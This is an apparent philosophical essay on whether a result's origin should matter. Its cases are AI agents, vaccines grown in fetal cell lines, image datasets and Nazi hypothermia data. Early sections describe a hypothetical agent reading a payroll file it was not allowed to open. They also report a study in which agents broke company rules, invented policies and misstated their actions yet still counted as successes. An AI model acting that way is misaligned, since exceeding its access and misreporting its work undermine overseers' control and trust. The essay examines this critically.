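# Whether the provenance of a result should matter to an AI system's judgment

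## What it means to judge a result by its origin

The provenance of a result is the history of who or what produced it, from what, by what means and with whose permission. Courts and scientific journals have long had to decide whether to treat a result with a bad history the same as one with a good history. AI systems raise the issue again because they learn from material that other people made and increasingly fetch more of it themselves. The question is whether an AI system, and the people who oversee it, should weigh how a result came about as well as whether it is correct and useful.

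A manager asks two AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or email, for the average salary of nurses at a certain hospital. One agent finds the figure in a table that the hospital publishes. The other opens an internal payroll summary that it had no permission to read. Both return $84,000, which is correct, and any calculation that uses the figure will come out the same whichever agent supplied it. The manager still has to decide whether to believe the figure, whether to use it, whether to count the second agent's work as a success, and whether to tell the hospital. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

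Tests of AI agents mostly judge success by the outcome. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that an agent that bypasses an authorization step then gets the same score as one that follows every step. They regraded the work of three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A success now counted only if the agent had also kept to the company's rules, described those rules and the customer's data truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed this stricter test, depending on the model. It also changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on outcomes alone but lost by 16% to 27% under the stricter test. GPT-5, one of the three models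 tested, did the grading, but the researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with it about 94% of the time. Many of the violations were misstatements, such as an invented price or policy, so the percentages do not measure how often agents open forbidden files.

### Provenance and taint

The standard technical definition of provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) describes provenance as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to assess its "quality, reliability or trustworthiness". *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) goes beyond how far someone can rely on the data. It proposes logging the chain of inputs to an automated decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, so that overseers can work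 out who must answer for it. A company that gets personal data from a supplier needs to know the conditions on which the supplier obtained them, partly because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. The company might have no right to hold a customer list even if the list is perfectly accurate.

A result is tainted if producing it involved wrongdoing or a broken rule, whether or not the result is accurate. The second agent's $84,000 is tainted even though it is correct, and a figure that is wrong only because of an honest arithmetic mistake is not tainted. The definition covers trivial breaches as well as serious ones, so calling a result tainted leaves open how much the taint matters, if at all.

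Taint can enter an AI system through its inputs, which include training data, the documents it reads and the outputs of its tools. It can also attach to what the system produces, whether an answer, a proof or a whole model. A clean input can yield a tainted output, as when the hospital compiled its payroll summary properly but the agent should not have read it. An agent can also obey every instruction and still base its answer on a document that someone else stole.

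People disagree about how far taint passes from an origin to a result. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule for models that descend from one whose training infringed copyright. Taint would pass to any model "principally derived" from the first. That includes a model that starts from the first one's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), merges them with its own, or is trained to imitate the first. It also includes a model for which the first one generated a material portion of the training text. If a developer took a lawfully trained model and trained it further on licensed company data alone, the result would ordinarily not be tainted. The rule is not settled law, and its reach depends heavily on what counts as a material portion.

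The AI system and its overseers also face different decisions. In the middle of a task, the system has to choose whether to open the file, whether to rely on a document of doubtful history, and whether to mention where a number came from. Overseers (developers, the businesses that deploy the system, regulators, courts) decide beforehand what to permit and afterwards what to reward and what to keep. Some developers expect the system itself to exercise judgment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, mostly gives factors to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments", along with a few things the model should never do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that decides which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The origin of an instruction therefore helps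 determine whether the model should follow it, but this does not imply that the origin of a factual claim should determine whether the model believes it.

One could reasonably want both a system that never opens the payroll file and overseers who use the number once they have it.

### The content-only view

The content-only view holds that people and AI systems should judge a result only by its accuracy and usefulness. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic defence of the part about accuracy in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* (1960). He imagines a reader who doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning to London early. If the reader learned that the editor had a telephone call from the Prime Minister's office, they could still ask who took the call and how that person knew whose voice it was, and each answer would raise more questions, without end. A sensible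 reader would instead ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office to check the fact. Popper argues that we should ask "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" rather than which sources of knowledge are best. Every source is sometimes wrong, so a claim's origin is never enough reason to accept it. He allows an exception for history, where testing a claim often means examining where the documents came from.

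Scientists have a similar professional norm, which Merton (1942) called universalism in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Under this norm, they must judge all truth-claims by the same impersonal criteria, "whatever their source". Merton's example was that no Nazi race law could invalidate the Haber process, an industrial method of making ammonia.

Logicians call breaking this norm the genetic fallacy, which means concluding that a claim is true or false solely because of where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which attacked proposed smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany had passed one first. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the usual explanation of the error. Whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat, not on whether the person who believes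 it is a priest or a convict, or whether the belief came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

There is also a practical argument, which I think is harder to answer. Refusing to use the $84,000 figure will not undo the wrong of opening the file, and somebody may have to spend time or money finding the same number again. If the agent misbehaved, its overseers can correct the agent and keep the figure. If the result were a medical finding instead of a salary, discarding it could lead to deaths.

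The charge of fallacy, though, applies only to some judgments based on origin. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a textbook chapter, limits the error to conclusions about whether a claim is true or false. A manager who accepts that the figure is correct but still declines to use it has not drawn that kind of conclusion. Even when the only question is whether a result is true, its origin is sometimes informative.

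### Four reasons to look at origin

Origin can matter because it is evidence of how reliable a result is likely to be. In Klement's example, a person with good eyesight sees a cat from a few feet away in daylight, and it is not a fallacy to infer that the person's belief is probably true. It is harder to infer from a belief's origin that the belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason for holding it but doesn't show that it is false. Origin counts against a claim only if the source is wrong more often than right.

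The deterrence reason is that accepting tainted results rewards the conduct that produced them. If both agents earn full marks, and training reinforces whatever earns marks, then training will favour using the forbidden file wherever that is quicker. American courts give a similar rationale for the exclusionary rule, which keeps some illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. The argument works only if refusing a result affects what someone does next.

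Using a tainted result may make the user complicit in the wrong behind it. *Large image datasets* (2020), an early statement of this worry in AI, likened models built on photographs of people without their consent to jewellery made with blood diamonds, and suggested that the moral problem extends to every later application. The comparison mixes complicity with support for future wrongs, since buying blood diamonds also funds further violence. Complicity would remain even if the purchase funded nothing, and philosophers disagree about how far removed from a wrong a user can be and still be complicit in it.

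The claims reason concerns what others may owe the people who were wronged, such as consent, credit, payment or deletion. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes thieves who publish a company's job applications and the decisions of the AI system that matches applicants to jobs. Researchers save a copy to find out whether the system is biased, but many applicants then ask for every copy to be destroyed. Nobody doubts that the data are genuine, and the research might help future applicants, but the researchers still have a reason to honor the request. People can also owe credit when nobody objects to the use. Merton wanted scientists to ignore a finding's source when deciding whether to accept it, but he also held that discoverers keep a claim to recognition for it.

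### What an independent check removes

A short calculation separates the evidence reason from the others. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. One source gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and another does so 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would assert the claim if it were false. For the better source this ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so its assertion raises the claim's probability to 90%. For the weaker source the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%. For the eight-ball it is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the probability stays at 50%. So far, the difference between the better and weaker sources changes the claim's probability by 30 percentage points.

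Now add a perfect independent check, one that confirms every true claim and rejects every false one. If it confirms the claim, the probability is 100% whichever source made it; if it rejects the claim, the probability is 0%. In the language of probability theory the check "screens off" the source:

P(claim | check, source) = P(claim | check)

Once we know the result of the check, learning the source doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. Popper made the same point without the mathematics when he said that people who find independent corroboration often stop caring about sources.

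Real checks fall short of this, but a good one comes close. A check that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99 when it confirms a claim. The better source's claim rises to 891 to 1, or 99.9%, and the weaker source's to 148.5 to 1, or 99.3%. The gap between them shrinks from thirty points to about half a point. The check has to be independent, because a second reading of the same out-of-date payroll file would repeat any mistake in it. It also covers only the claim it tests, so the weaker source's next claim, if nobody checks it, is still only 60% likely to be true.

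All of this removes the evidence reason for considering where this particular result came from, but the other reasons remain. Confirming that nurses earn $84,000 on average does not change what the agent learns from being rewarded, whether the manager shares responsibility for the intrusion, or what anyone owes the hospital.

When people object to a result because of its history, one way to test the objection is to imagine two results that are equally certain to be correct and differ only in how they came about. If there is no reason to treat them differently, the objection was about accuracy, and better checking will answer it. Any reason that remains has to come from deterrence, complicity or the claims of people who were wronged, and more checking will not help.

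In American trade secret law, the origin of information matters even when two copies are equally accurate. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a rival who works out a company's secret formula independently, or by taking the product apart, has acquired it properly, but one who steals the formula and uses it has misappropriated it. The definition of misappropriation also covers a later user who knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from a thief.

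The same section limits trade secrets to information that others could not readily find by proper means, so the nurses' average salary, which the hospital publishes, is not a trade secret. If accuracy is held fixed, there is little case against using the $84,000. The manager can cite the public table, and the remaining concern is mostly with correcting the agent. If there were no public table and the figure existed only in a file the hospital meant to keep private, using the number itself would be harder to defend, because the hospital could have refused to give it.

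## Vaccines grown in cells from aborted fetuses, and how far complicity reaches

Manufacturers grow the viruses for several common vaccines in human cells descended from those of two fetuses aborted in the 1960s. The vaccines work, so the evidence reason gives nobody grounds to refuse them. People who see nothing wrong in the abortions have little cause to call the vaccines tainted. But people who agree that the abortions were gravely wrong disagree about whether they may use the vaccines, which makes this a good case for studying complicity.

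A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so one sample can supply manufacturers for decades. The biologist Leonard Hayflick developed one such line, WI-38, from the lung cells of a female fetus aborted because her family felt they had too many children. J.P. Jacobs developed another, MRC-5, from the lung cells of a 14-week male fetus after a woman in the UK had an abortion for "psychiatric reasons". The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Catholic Church on bioethics, lists vaccines made with these lines against rubella, chickenpox, hepatitis A, polio and rabies in *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005). The rubella vaccine has a second link to abortion, because the virus in it came from an infected aborted fetus.

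Rubella is usually mild in children but can badly damage a fetus. By the Academy's figures, a 1964 epidemic in the United States led to 11,250 miscarriages and abortions, 2,100 newborn deaths and 11,600 cases of deafness. Opponents of abortion therefore have a reason to want the vaccine. The Academy holds parents who refuse it responsible if their unvaccinated child infects a pregnant woman and she then aborts a malformed fetus.

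### The Catholic analysis

Catholic theologians have long debated when someone may do something that helps another person do wrong, which they call cooperation with evil. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and the Church always forbids it. Cooperation is material if the helper does not share that intention. *Appropriation of Evil* (Kaveny, 2000) describes a traditional case in which a locksmith opens a safe for robbers at gunpoint. Whether material cooperation is permissible depends on how much harm it does, what the helper would lose by refusing, and how closely the help is connected to the wrong.

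The Academy measures closeness in two ways. Cooperation is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, and mediate if the helper only supplies something that makes the act possible. It is also proximate or remote, depending on how close it is to the act in time or material connection. The Academy also distinguishes active cooperation from passive cooperation, which means failing to denounce or prevent a wrong despite a duty to do so.

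It then applies these terms to the people who make, sell and use the vaccines. It condemns making and selling them in principle, because this could encourage more abortions for the same purpose. It considers doctors and parents who use them to be cooperating only very remotely in the original abortions, though more closely in the marketing of the vaccines. It says they must choose an alternative if one exists, and press governments and companies to provide one if it does not. Meanwhile, they may use the existing vaccine if going without it would put children or the wider population at serious risk. The duty therefore varied by country. In 2005 Japan had rubella vaccines grown in rabbit and quail cells, but the United States had no alternative for rubella, chickenpox or hepatitis A.

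Researchers face a stricter rule. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, considers a "criterion of independence" adopted by some ethics committees, which lets scientists use cells of illicit origin if they had no part in the act that produced them. The Congregation says this separation is necessary but may not be enough. In its view, researchers who condemn an injustice contradict themselves if they accept material that others obtained through it, and they risk making the practice look acceptable. It concludes that they should refuse the cells even if they had no dealings with the people who performed the abortions. It still allows parents to use a vaccine made with such cells when a child's health is in danger, and it holds that employees with no say over which cells their organization uses bear less responsibility than those who decide.

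The Church's position on users has since softened somewhat. The B.C. Catholic's *No morally relevant cooperation between vaccines and abortion* takes its title from the conclusion the Academy reached in 2017. Covid-19 then brought the question to far more people. The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine relied on another fetal line, HEK-293, and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on a different one, PER.C6. *Which Vaccine?* notes that little is known about the women whose abortions supplied lines such as HEK-293 in the early 1970s. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) allowed Catholics to take these vaccines when they could not get one without ethical problems, including when the authorities gave them no choice of vaccine. It describes the cooperation as passive, material and remote, and the pandemic as a danger grave enough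 to lift the duty to avoid such cooperation. Users still had to oppose abortion, and those who refused the vaccines had to do their utmost to avoid spreading the virus.

Some Catholics, including Balák (2017) in *Never-Ending Story of the Use of Vaccines Derived from Aborted Infants*, think this reasoning gives too much weight to good consequences. By contrast, *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that Catholic objectors have a weak case because their own Church permits the vaccines. That permission shows that Catholic doctrine does not forbid vaccination, but a person may still have reasons to decline something permissible. Austriaco (2021) takes roughly this view in *Prudential Use of the Morally Controversial COVID-19 Vaccines*, arguing that using the vaccines is not intrinsically evil, so each person must decide prudently.

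### Contributing to an act that is already over

The Academy's 2005 document and the Congregation's 2020 note both describe someone who uses the vaccine as cooperating, if only remotely, in the original abortion. Taken literally, this is puzzling, because vaccinating a child against rubella today cannot have helped bring about an abortion in the 1960s. Calling the cooperation passive doesn't help much, since parents who were not yet born could not have prevented the abortion. They can still condemn it, but they can do that and vaccinate their child too.

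Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice must make a causal difference. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) argues that an accomplice must. Principals make a difference to the world directly, and accomplices make one by influencing what principals do. On this account, no user of the vaccine is an accomplice to the abortion. Gardner allows that profiting from a past wrong may be a separate wrong. He imagines multinational companies that earn higher returns because a country built its infrastructure with slave labour. These companies arguably compound the wrong, but he thinks calling this complicity can be misleading.

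*Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) argues that people can be accomplices without affecting what happens. In a New Zealand case Kutz discusses, a man named Larkin overheard a plan to rob a liquor store and went to stand guard outside without telling the burglars. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was complete, so it convicted him as an accessory after the fact rather than as an accomplice. Kutz points out that if Larkin had come in time, he would have been an accomplice even if the burglars never needed a warning and never knew he was there. Similarly, someone who hands a murderer a spare gun is complicit even if the first gun works. For Kutz, it is enough that the help could have made a difference and that the helper meant it to.

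Kutz then asks why timing should excuse anyone. In an Alabama case from 1894, a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law planned to kill. If the telegram had arrived moments after the shooting, no court would have convicted Tally as an accomplice, although his intention and his act would have been the same. Kutz sees a limited case for holding people responsible for approving a wrong after it happens, especially when their approval makes it more likely to happen again. His main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending harsh interrogations, some of which may already have taken place.

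Even under this broad theory, most users of the vaccines are not complicit. Larkin and Tally wanted the crimes to succeed, and the lawyers endorsed what interrogators had done. A parent who thinks the abortion was wrong and vaccinates a child against rubella does neither. An official who publicly praised the abortions as justified by the vaccine would be closer to ratifying them.

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, treats complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on factors such as how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for the contribution, how much it contributes to the wrong, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. This makes sense of the Catholic distinction between a researcher who chooses the cells and an employee who has no say. It gives little reason to blame a vaccinated child's parents for the abortion,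 even if they believe it was a grave wrong, because they contributed nothing to it and do not share its purpose.

### What a later user may still do wrong

Kaveny agrees that cooperation is the wrong category, but she doesn't conclude that later use is innocent. A cooperator contributes to someone else's wrongdoing. In the opposite case, which she calls appropriation of evil, a person uses the fruits or by-products of someone else's wrongdoing for their own ends. An appropriator can rely on the wrongdoing without intending it. An undertaker who opens an office near Al Capone's headquarters expects murders and makes money from them, but has no influence over whether they happen.

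Kaveny thinks the danger is mainly to the user's character. The worst case is ratification, in which the user adopts the wrongful act as if it were their own. In milder cases, users who come to depend on a benefit may start to see its source more favourably, which she calls seepage. They may also deceive themselves about their motives. The undertaker, for example, could easily believe that he would turn Capone in if he had the chance.

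Kaveny suggests asking whether the user wants what the wrongdoer was trying to produce or only a by-product, whether their purposes overlap, whether the user has a just claim to the benefit, and whether another source exists. She finds research on tissue from abortions less troubling in some respects than the use of data from Nazi experiments, because the Nazis experimented to get the data, whereas clinics do not perform abortions to get tissue. But abortion continues, so researchers may come to rely on a steady supply of tissue and become reluctant to oppose abortion. The vaccines seem less troubling than tissue research, since the cell lines need no new abortions to keep them going. All of this depends on the psychological claim that benefiting from wrongdoing affects the person who benefits, which Kaveny supports with examples rather than measurements. A parent whose child has one injection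 may not be much affected.

Use can also encourage future wrongs, and it can help cause them because it comes first. In the late 1980s the American government considered whether to fund transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses. John Robertson, a law professor, argued that researchers who played no part in a woman's decision were no more complicit in it than surgeons who transplant organs from murder victims are in the murders. James Burtchaell, a theologian, replied that regularly using the tissue would make researchers partners of the abortion providers, whatever they thought of abortion. Kaveny's distinction between intending and predicting supports Robertson when researchers only take what is available. She adds that if they signed a contract requiring a clinic to supply a certain number of fetal remains each year, they might well intend that number of abortions.

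Writing about embryonic stem cells in 2002, the bioethicist Ronald Green distinguished several ways that accepting a benefit can encourage a wrong. Someone who accepts the benefit might get another person to commit the wrong, might reward people who committed it and so lead them to do it again, or might help the practice seem legitimate. Getting a vaccine grown in WI-38 cells does not involve the first, and it is hard to see how it involves the second, because the women who had the abortions gained nothing from later sales. The third is also the Congregation's worry about appearing to accept abortion. These concerns are versions of the deterrence reason, so they give no reason to refuse the vaccine if nobody would have an abortion because a vaccine exists, or think better of abortion because a neighbour was vaccinated.

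A further reply is that beneficiaries can owe something without having done anything wrong. The political theorist Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who gain from an injustice can have duties to its victims even if they did not choose the gain. On this view, someone who sincerely condemns an injustice should be unwilling to keep its proceeds while the victims go uncompensated. The Congregation makes a similar appeal to consistency when it criticizes researchers who condemn abortion but accept the cells. Goodin later argued in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* that beneficiaries may have to give up their gains even when nobody can identify the right recipient.

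Both arguments work better for land or money than for immunity. A vaccinated child cannot return immunity to anyone, and losing it would endanger other people. Those who think the fetus was the victim cannot compensate it. If the women were also wronged, for example because nobody asked their permission to use the tissue, it would be hard to find them now. People can still support other ways of making vaccines, as the Academy asks parents to do. That duty falls more heavily on manufacturers, which profit from the cells and can pay for research into alternatives.

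### The "blood diamond" comparison

*Large image datasets* compares image models to blood diamonds, which raises the same puzzle. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) listed widely used photograph collections, one with more than 300 million images, and put the number of consensual images in each at zero. In a version of ImageNet, a dataset central to the development of image recognition, they found more than 83,000 pictures containing people. They considered even apparently harmless applications tainted, and gave the example of art made with tools such as Artbreeder, which use models that other people had already trained.

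An artist who opens Artbreeder did not collect the photographs and cannot change whether someone collected them, so the artist is closer to the vaccine user than to someone who buys a blood diamond. Even a developer who downloads a free dataset sends no money to its makers. But Prabhu and Birhane describe a kind of encouragement that involves no payment. They say that ImageNet fostered a culture in which researchers treated pictures of real people as raw material, and that the lack of scrutiny emboldened companies and universities to build larger and more secretive collections. Larger collections did follow, but that alone does not show that refusing to use ImageNet would have made them smaller or fewer.

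Developers of image models fare worse under Kaveny's questions than makers of vaccines do. Dataset creators collected the photographs so that computers could learn from them, and developers use them for that purpose, whereas the women who had the abortions were not trying to produce a vaccine. Developers could also get photographs with permission. Prabhu and Birhane suggest paying people who consent, though they worry that only rich organizations could afford such datasets and that most of the people in them would be poor.

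The two cases also differ because the abortions ended in the 1960s, while a dataset can keep exposing the people in it. Prabhu and Birhane used a face search engine to identify some of the women in intimate photographs, and they cite research that recovered training photographs from face-recognition models. Anyone who distributes such a dataset or model may be adding to the harm now, so even Gardner's causal test could count that person as complicit.

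*Automating Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis (Birhane, 2021), keeps the comparison in a section on the "blood diamond effect". Press coverage of an early version of the audit led the curators of Tiny Images to withdraw the collection, which held 79 million pictures and included racist labels. New users could no longer get it from them, but the withdrawal did not affect models already trained on the pictures.

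## The Dachau hypothermia data and other results of unethical research

At Dachau, a Nazi concentration camp near Munich, doctors froze prisoners to get measurements. Later scientists used those measurements for much the same purpose the doctors had, to keep people alive in cold water. Provenance also matters as evidence here, unlike with the vaccines, because experts disagree about whether the measurements are reliable.

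### What the doctors did, and who used the results

The German air force wanted to know how long pilots who came down in the North Sea could survive, and how to revive those it rescued. Three of its doctors, Holzlöhner, Finke and Rascher, began experiments at Dachau on 15 August 1942. Rascher continued without the other two from October until May 1943. The Internationaler Suchdienst, an archive that traces victims of Nazi persecution, puts the number of prisoners at 50 to 60 for the first period and 220 to 240 for the second in its report *Pseudo-medizinische Versuche im KL Dachau* (1969).

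Pozos describes the method in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. The doctors put prisoners, some naked and some in flying gear, into a tank of ice water at roughly 2 to 12°C. Prisoners who protested faced immediate death. The doctors recorded body temperature, heartbeat and the chemistry of the blood and urine as each prisoner cooled. They then tried to warm the survivors with hot baths, blankets, massage, a heated sleeping bag, and contact with naked women whom Rascher forced to take part.

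Nobody knows how many people died in the experiments. The American investigator's report lists 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, but Walter Neff, a prisoner who assisted Rascher, put the deaths at 80 to 90. One survivor, whose testimony appears in *Witness to Barbarism*, remembered a nurse telling him that only ten of 300 could stand it.

The doctors concluded that people who die of cold die of heart failure. They also reported that body temperature keeps falling for a while after rescue, an effect now called afterdrop, and that a hot bath revives people better than slow warming. The last finding contradicted the usual medical advice, but according to Pozos, a Russian scientist had reported it in animals in 1894, and a German air force researcher had recently found it again in guinea pigs.

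The results survived because Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, kept Rascher's letters and reports, and American soldiers found them in a mine. Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor, summarized them in 1945. He wrote that Rascher had "wallowed in blood" but had apparently settled how to treat exposure to cold, and he urged American rescue services to adopt the hot bath at once. By 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?*, at least 45 research articles had drawn on or cited data from Nazi experiments, most of them about hypothermia. The first appeared in 1946 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In 1955 a team of doctors cited Alexander's report in an article on cooling patients for open-heart surgery, and in 1983 the Canadian biologist John Hayward used the Dachau data in testing survival suits for fishing boats.

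### Whether the data are reliable

Robert Berger, a Boston surgeon and Holocaust survivor (The Times of Israel, *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86*), published the most damaging review of the data in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (Mydske and Thomassen, 2020) quotes his verdict that the doctors had worked "without an orderly experimental protocol" and with inadequate methods, that their report was "riddled with inconsistencies", and that many of their conclusions did not follow from their facts. Berger also found evidence that they had falsified data and signs that they had invented some. He complained that they left out basic information such as the prisoners' ages and nutrition. Starving people have little fat to insulate them, so their cooling rates may be a poor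 guide to a healthy pilot's.

The surviving documents support the charge of inconsistency. In September 1942 Rascher wrote that in one series of tests everyone whose temperature fell to 28°C died, whatever the doctors did. The later joint report said that death occurred between 24.2 and 25.7°C, but a table that Pozos reproduces from the experiments lists seven deaths between 25.7 and 29.2°C. In May 1943 Rascher claimed to have cooled 57 people to about 26°C in the open air and rewarmed them all successfully. Slow cooling in air differs from fast cooling in water, so that last claim could be true, but the first three figures are hard to reconcile. The reported times to death also conflict. Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, notes that Rascher told Himmler the prisoners took 53 to 100 minutes to die, while his laboratory notes gave 80 minutes to five or six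 hours. Alexander had praised the work but later decided that parts of it were not dependable.

Berger's last argument concerned Rascher's character. Rascher had faked a drug against infection, and his wife had pretended to give birth to a child who was not hers to get money from Himmler. Himmler eventually had both of them shot. Pozos replies that Rascher did not work alone. Holzlöhner and Finke were trained scientists, and Holzlöhner was the main author of the joint report. This makes the data from the first period more credible, but not the data from the second, when Rascher was in charge and used most of the prisoners. Pozos also argues that the German military must have thought the data accurate, since it relied on them in wartime, but the military's belief does not show that they were accurate.

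A better defence is that some of the results agree with other evidence. American researchers compared the Dachau cooling curves with records of their own pilots who had survived in cold water, and the non-fatal part of the curves fell within the American range. In 1994 researchers warmed mildly chilled volunteers with another person's body heat and found, as Rascher had, that it did not work well. But checks like these also make the Dachau data less useful, because a doctor can now cite the 1994 study for the finding about body heat.

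Researchers wanted the Dachau data mainly because they cover near-fatal cooling, which no ethical experiment can study. Pozos never let a volunteer's temperature fall by more than 2°C. Hayward trusted the near-fatal part of Rascher's curve because its general shape matched what he knew from milder cooling. But agreement at mild temperatures tests only the part of the curve he could have measured himself. Animal experiments and accident records can help fill the gap, but only roughly. The data are therefore hardest to verify where they would be most valuable, and Berger's findings give good reason not to accept them without verification.

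### If the data were sound

Some critics went further than Berger and inferred bad science directly from bad ethics. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal*, refused to publish the Dachau data with Pozos's commentary. He asked how anyone could believe results from such a source, and then asked, "How can anyone want to believe it?" His second question shows a motive unrelated to accuracy. Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, thinks people are tempted to call the data useless to avoid the moral question. She argues that data are poor because of poor design and analysis, and that a wicked scientist can still design and analyze a study well.

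The results in the Pernkopf atlas are plainly sound. Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna, oversaw its highly detailed anatomical paintings. A university inquiry found in 1998 that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people during the Nazi period. Any surgeon can compare the paintings with the patient on the table, so Berger's kind of objection does not apply. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes a surgeon who consulted the atlas while preparing to operate on a woman with unbearable nerve pain. The operation left her free of pain for the first time in years.

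Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist whom Pozos consulted in 1988, first argued for using the data while condemning the experiments. In a newspaper column he wrote that scientists should use the Dachau data, because preventing a death "outweighs the protection of a memory", but that they should explain where the data came from and give the Nazi doctors no credit. He compared the data to a transplanted organ, which also brings some good out of a death. Cohen makes the comparison closer by supposing that a surgeon has murdered one patient for his heart, and that a second patient will die without it. Cohen thinks doctors must use the heart. The surgeon with the atlas also has a particular patient whom the book will help, whereas a scientist with a cooling curve can say only that it might help somebody someday.

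Cohen also sees some hypocrisy in using data while denouncing how others got them, because use lends the method legitimacy even if the author condemns it in a footnote. Such a footnote still has some value. From the 1950s to the 1980s, authors cited Alexander's report without hinting at what it contained, so a reader could have taken it for an ordinary military study. Cohen concludes that data may be used if the science is clearly valid, no other source exists and the data could save lives, and he wants the author to describe the atrocities in full.

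The opposite position is that the data should not be used. The ethicist Stephen Post argued in 1991 that because the experiments were "so appallingly unethical", it follows "prima facie" that using their results is unethical too. "Prima facie" means that the conclusion holds unless something outweighs it, which leaves room for emergencies. Post does not explain how the wrong passes from the experiment to a reader decades later. Howard Spiro, a physician at Yale, offered an explanation when he said that learning from the experiments makes the Nazis our partners in torturing the victims. But as with the vaccines, nobody today can contribute to something that ended in the 1940s. Immanuel Jakobovits, then Britain's Chief Rabbi, said instead that using the data would dishonour the dead. This makes refusal something owed to the victims, which is a more promising basis for it.

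An argument from human dignity develops the same idea. Kant held that people must never treat others merely as means. The Nazi doctors treated their prisoners entirely as means, and a scientist who uses their data arguably treats the same prisoners as a resource again, still without their consent. Pozos, who began the public debate because he wanted to use the data, now thinks that nobody should use them as a scientific benchmark, because this would imply that the prisoners were "physiological entities, not human beings". But learning from victims doesn't always imply this. Doctors learn from autopsies of murder victims without suggesting that the victims' lives mattered less. The Dachau data are a harder case, because the Nazi doctors killed people to get them.

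In a 2018 book on the debate, the philosopher Carol Quinn linked dignity to control. The experimenters took away their victims' control over their own lives and bodies, and she argued that survivors, or those who speak for the dead, should now control the data. Instead of a general ban, using the data would require something like their permission, though this works only if someone can speak for the victims.

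### What survivors said

Holocaust survivors and victims' relatives disagreed about whether to use the data. A former Dachau prisoner, two of whose friends went through Rascher's experiments, wrote in 1988 that he saw no reason not to use the results. A doctor whose parents had survived the Holocaust sympathized with the opponents, but he or she had treated children with brain damage from hypothermia and thought saving one child would be worth it. Rod Martel, whose grandmother died in a camp, challenged researchers to read the data beside photographs of the torture and to imagine their own parents in the tank. Susan Vigorito was three when she arrived at Auschwitz with her twin sister. Josef Mengele experimented on both of them, and her sister died. Vigorito found the word "data" sterile and said she was the real data.

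These views come from a handful of people, mostly ones who chose to write letters or speak in public, and cannot show what most survivors wanted. Pozos mentions only a small number of Dachau survivors who thought use permissible. He also reports that some relatives were angry when people questioned whether the data were valid. Refusing to use the data on the victims' behalf therefore means favoring some victims' wishes over others'. A rule that let each survivor decide about his or her own records would be easier to defend, but the Dachau reports combine many people's results, and most of those people are dead.

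Gillam avoids guessing at the victims' wishes. She considers the objection that using the data would be wrong, whatever good came of it, because it would play down the evil done to obtain them. She thinks this objection needs a foundation, and finds one in what a society owes to people it has failed to protect: recognition of the wrong, punishment of those responsible, compensation, and a refusal to forget or whitewash what happened. She thinks a society that has broadly met these obligations may use the data if it does so openly and condemns how they were obtained.

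It is doubtful that the obligations to the victims have been met. Cohen recounts that Carl Clauberg, who sterilized women at Auschwitz, later listed his position there on his business card, and that the German medical chamber refused to revoke his licence. The United States gave jobs to German scientists who may have been involved in lethal experiments. However, leaving a cooling curve unused would not have compensated a survivor or put Clauberg on trial. The failure to meet these obligations is a reason to meet them now, but it is less clear why it should also be a reason to withhold a treatment from somebody else.

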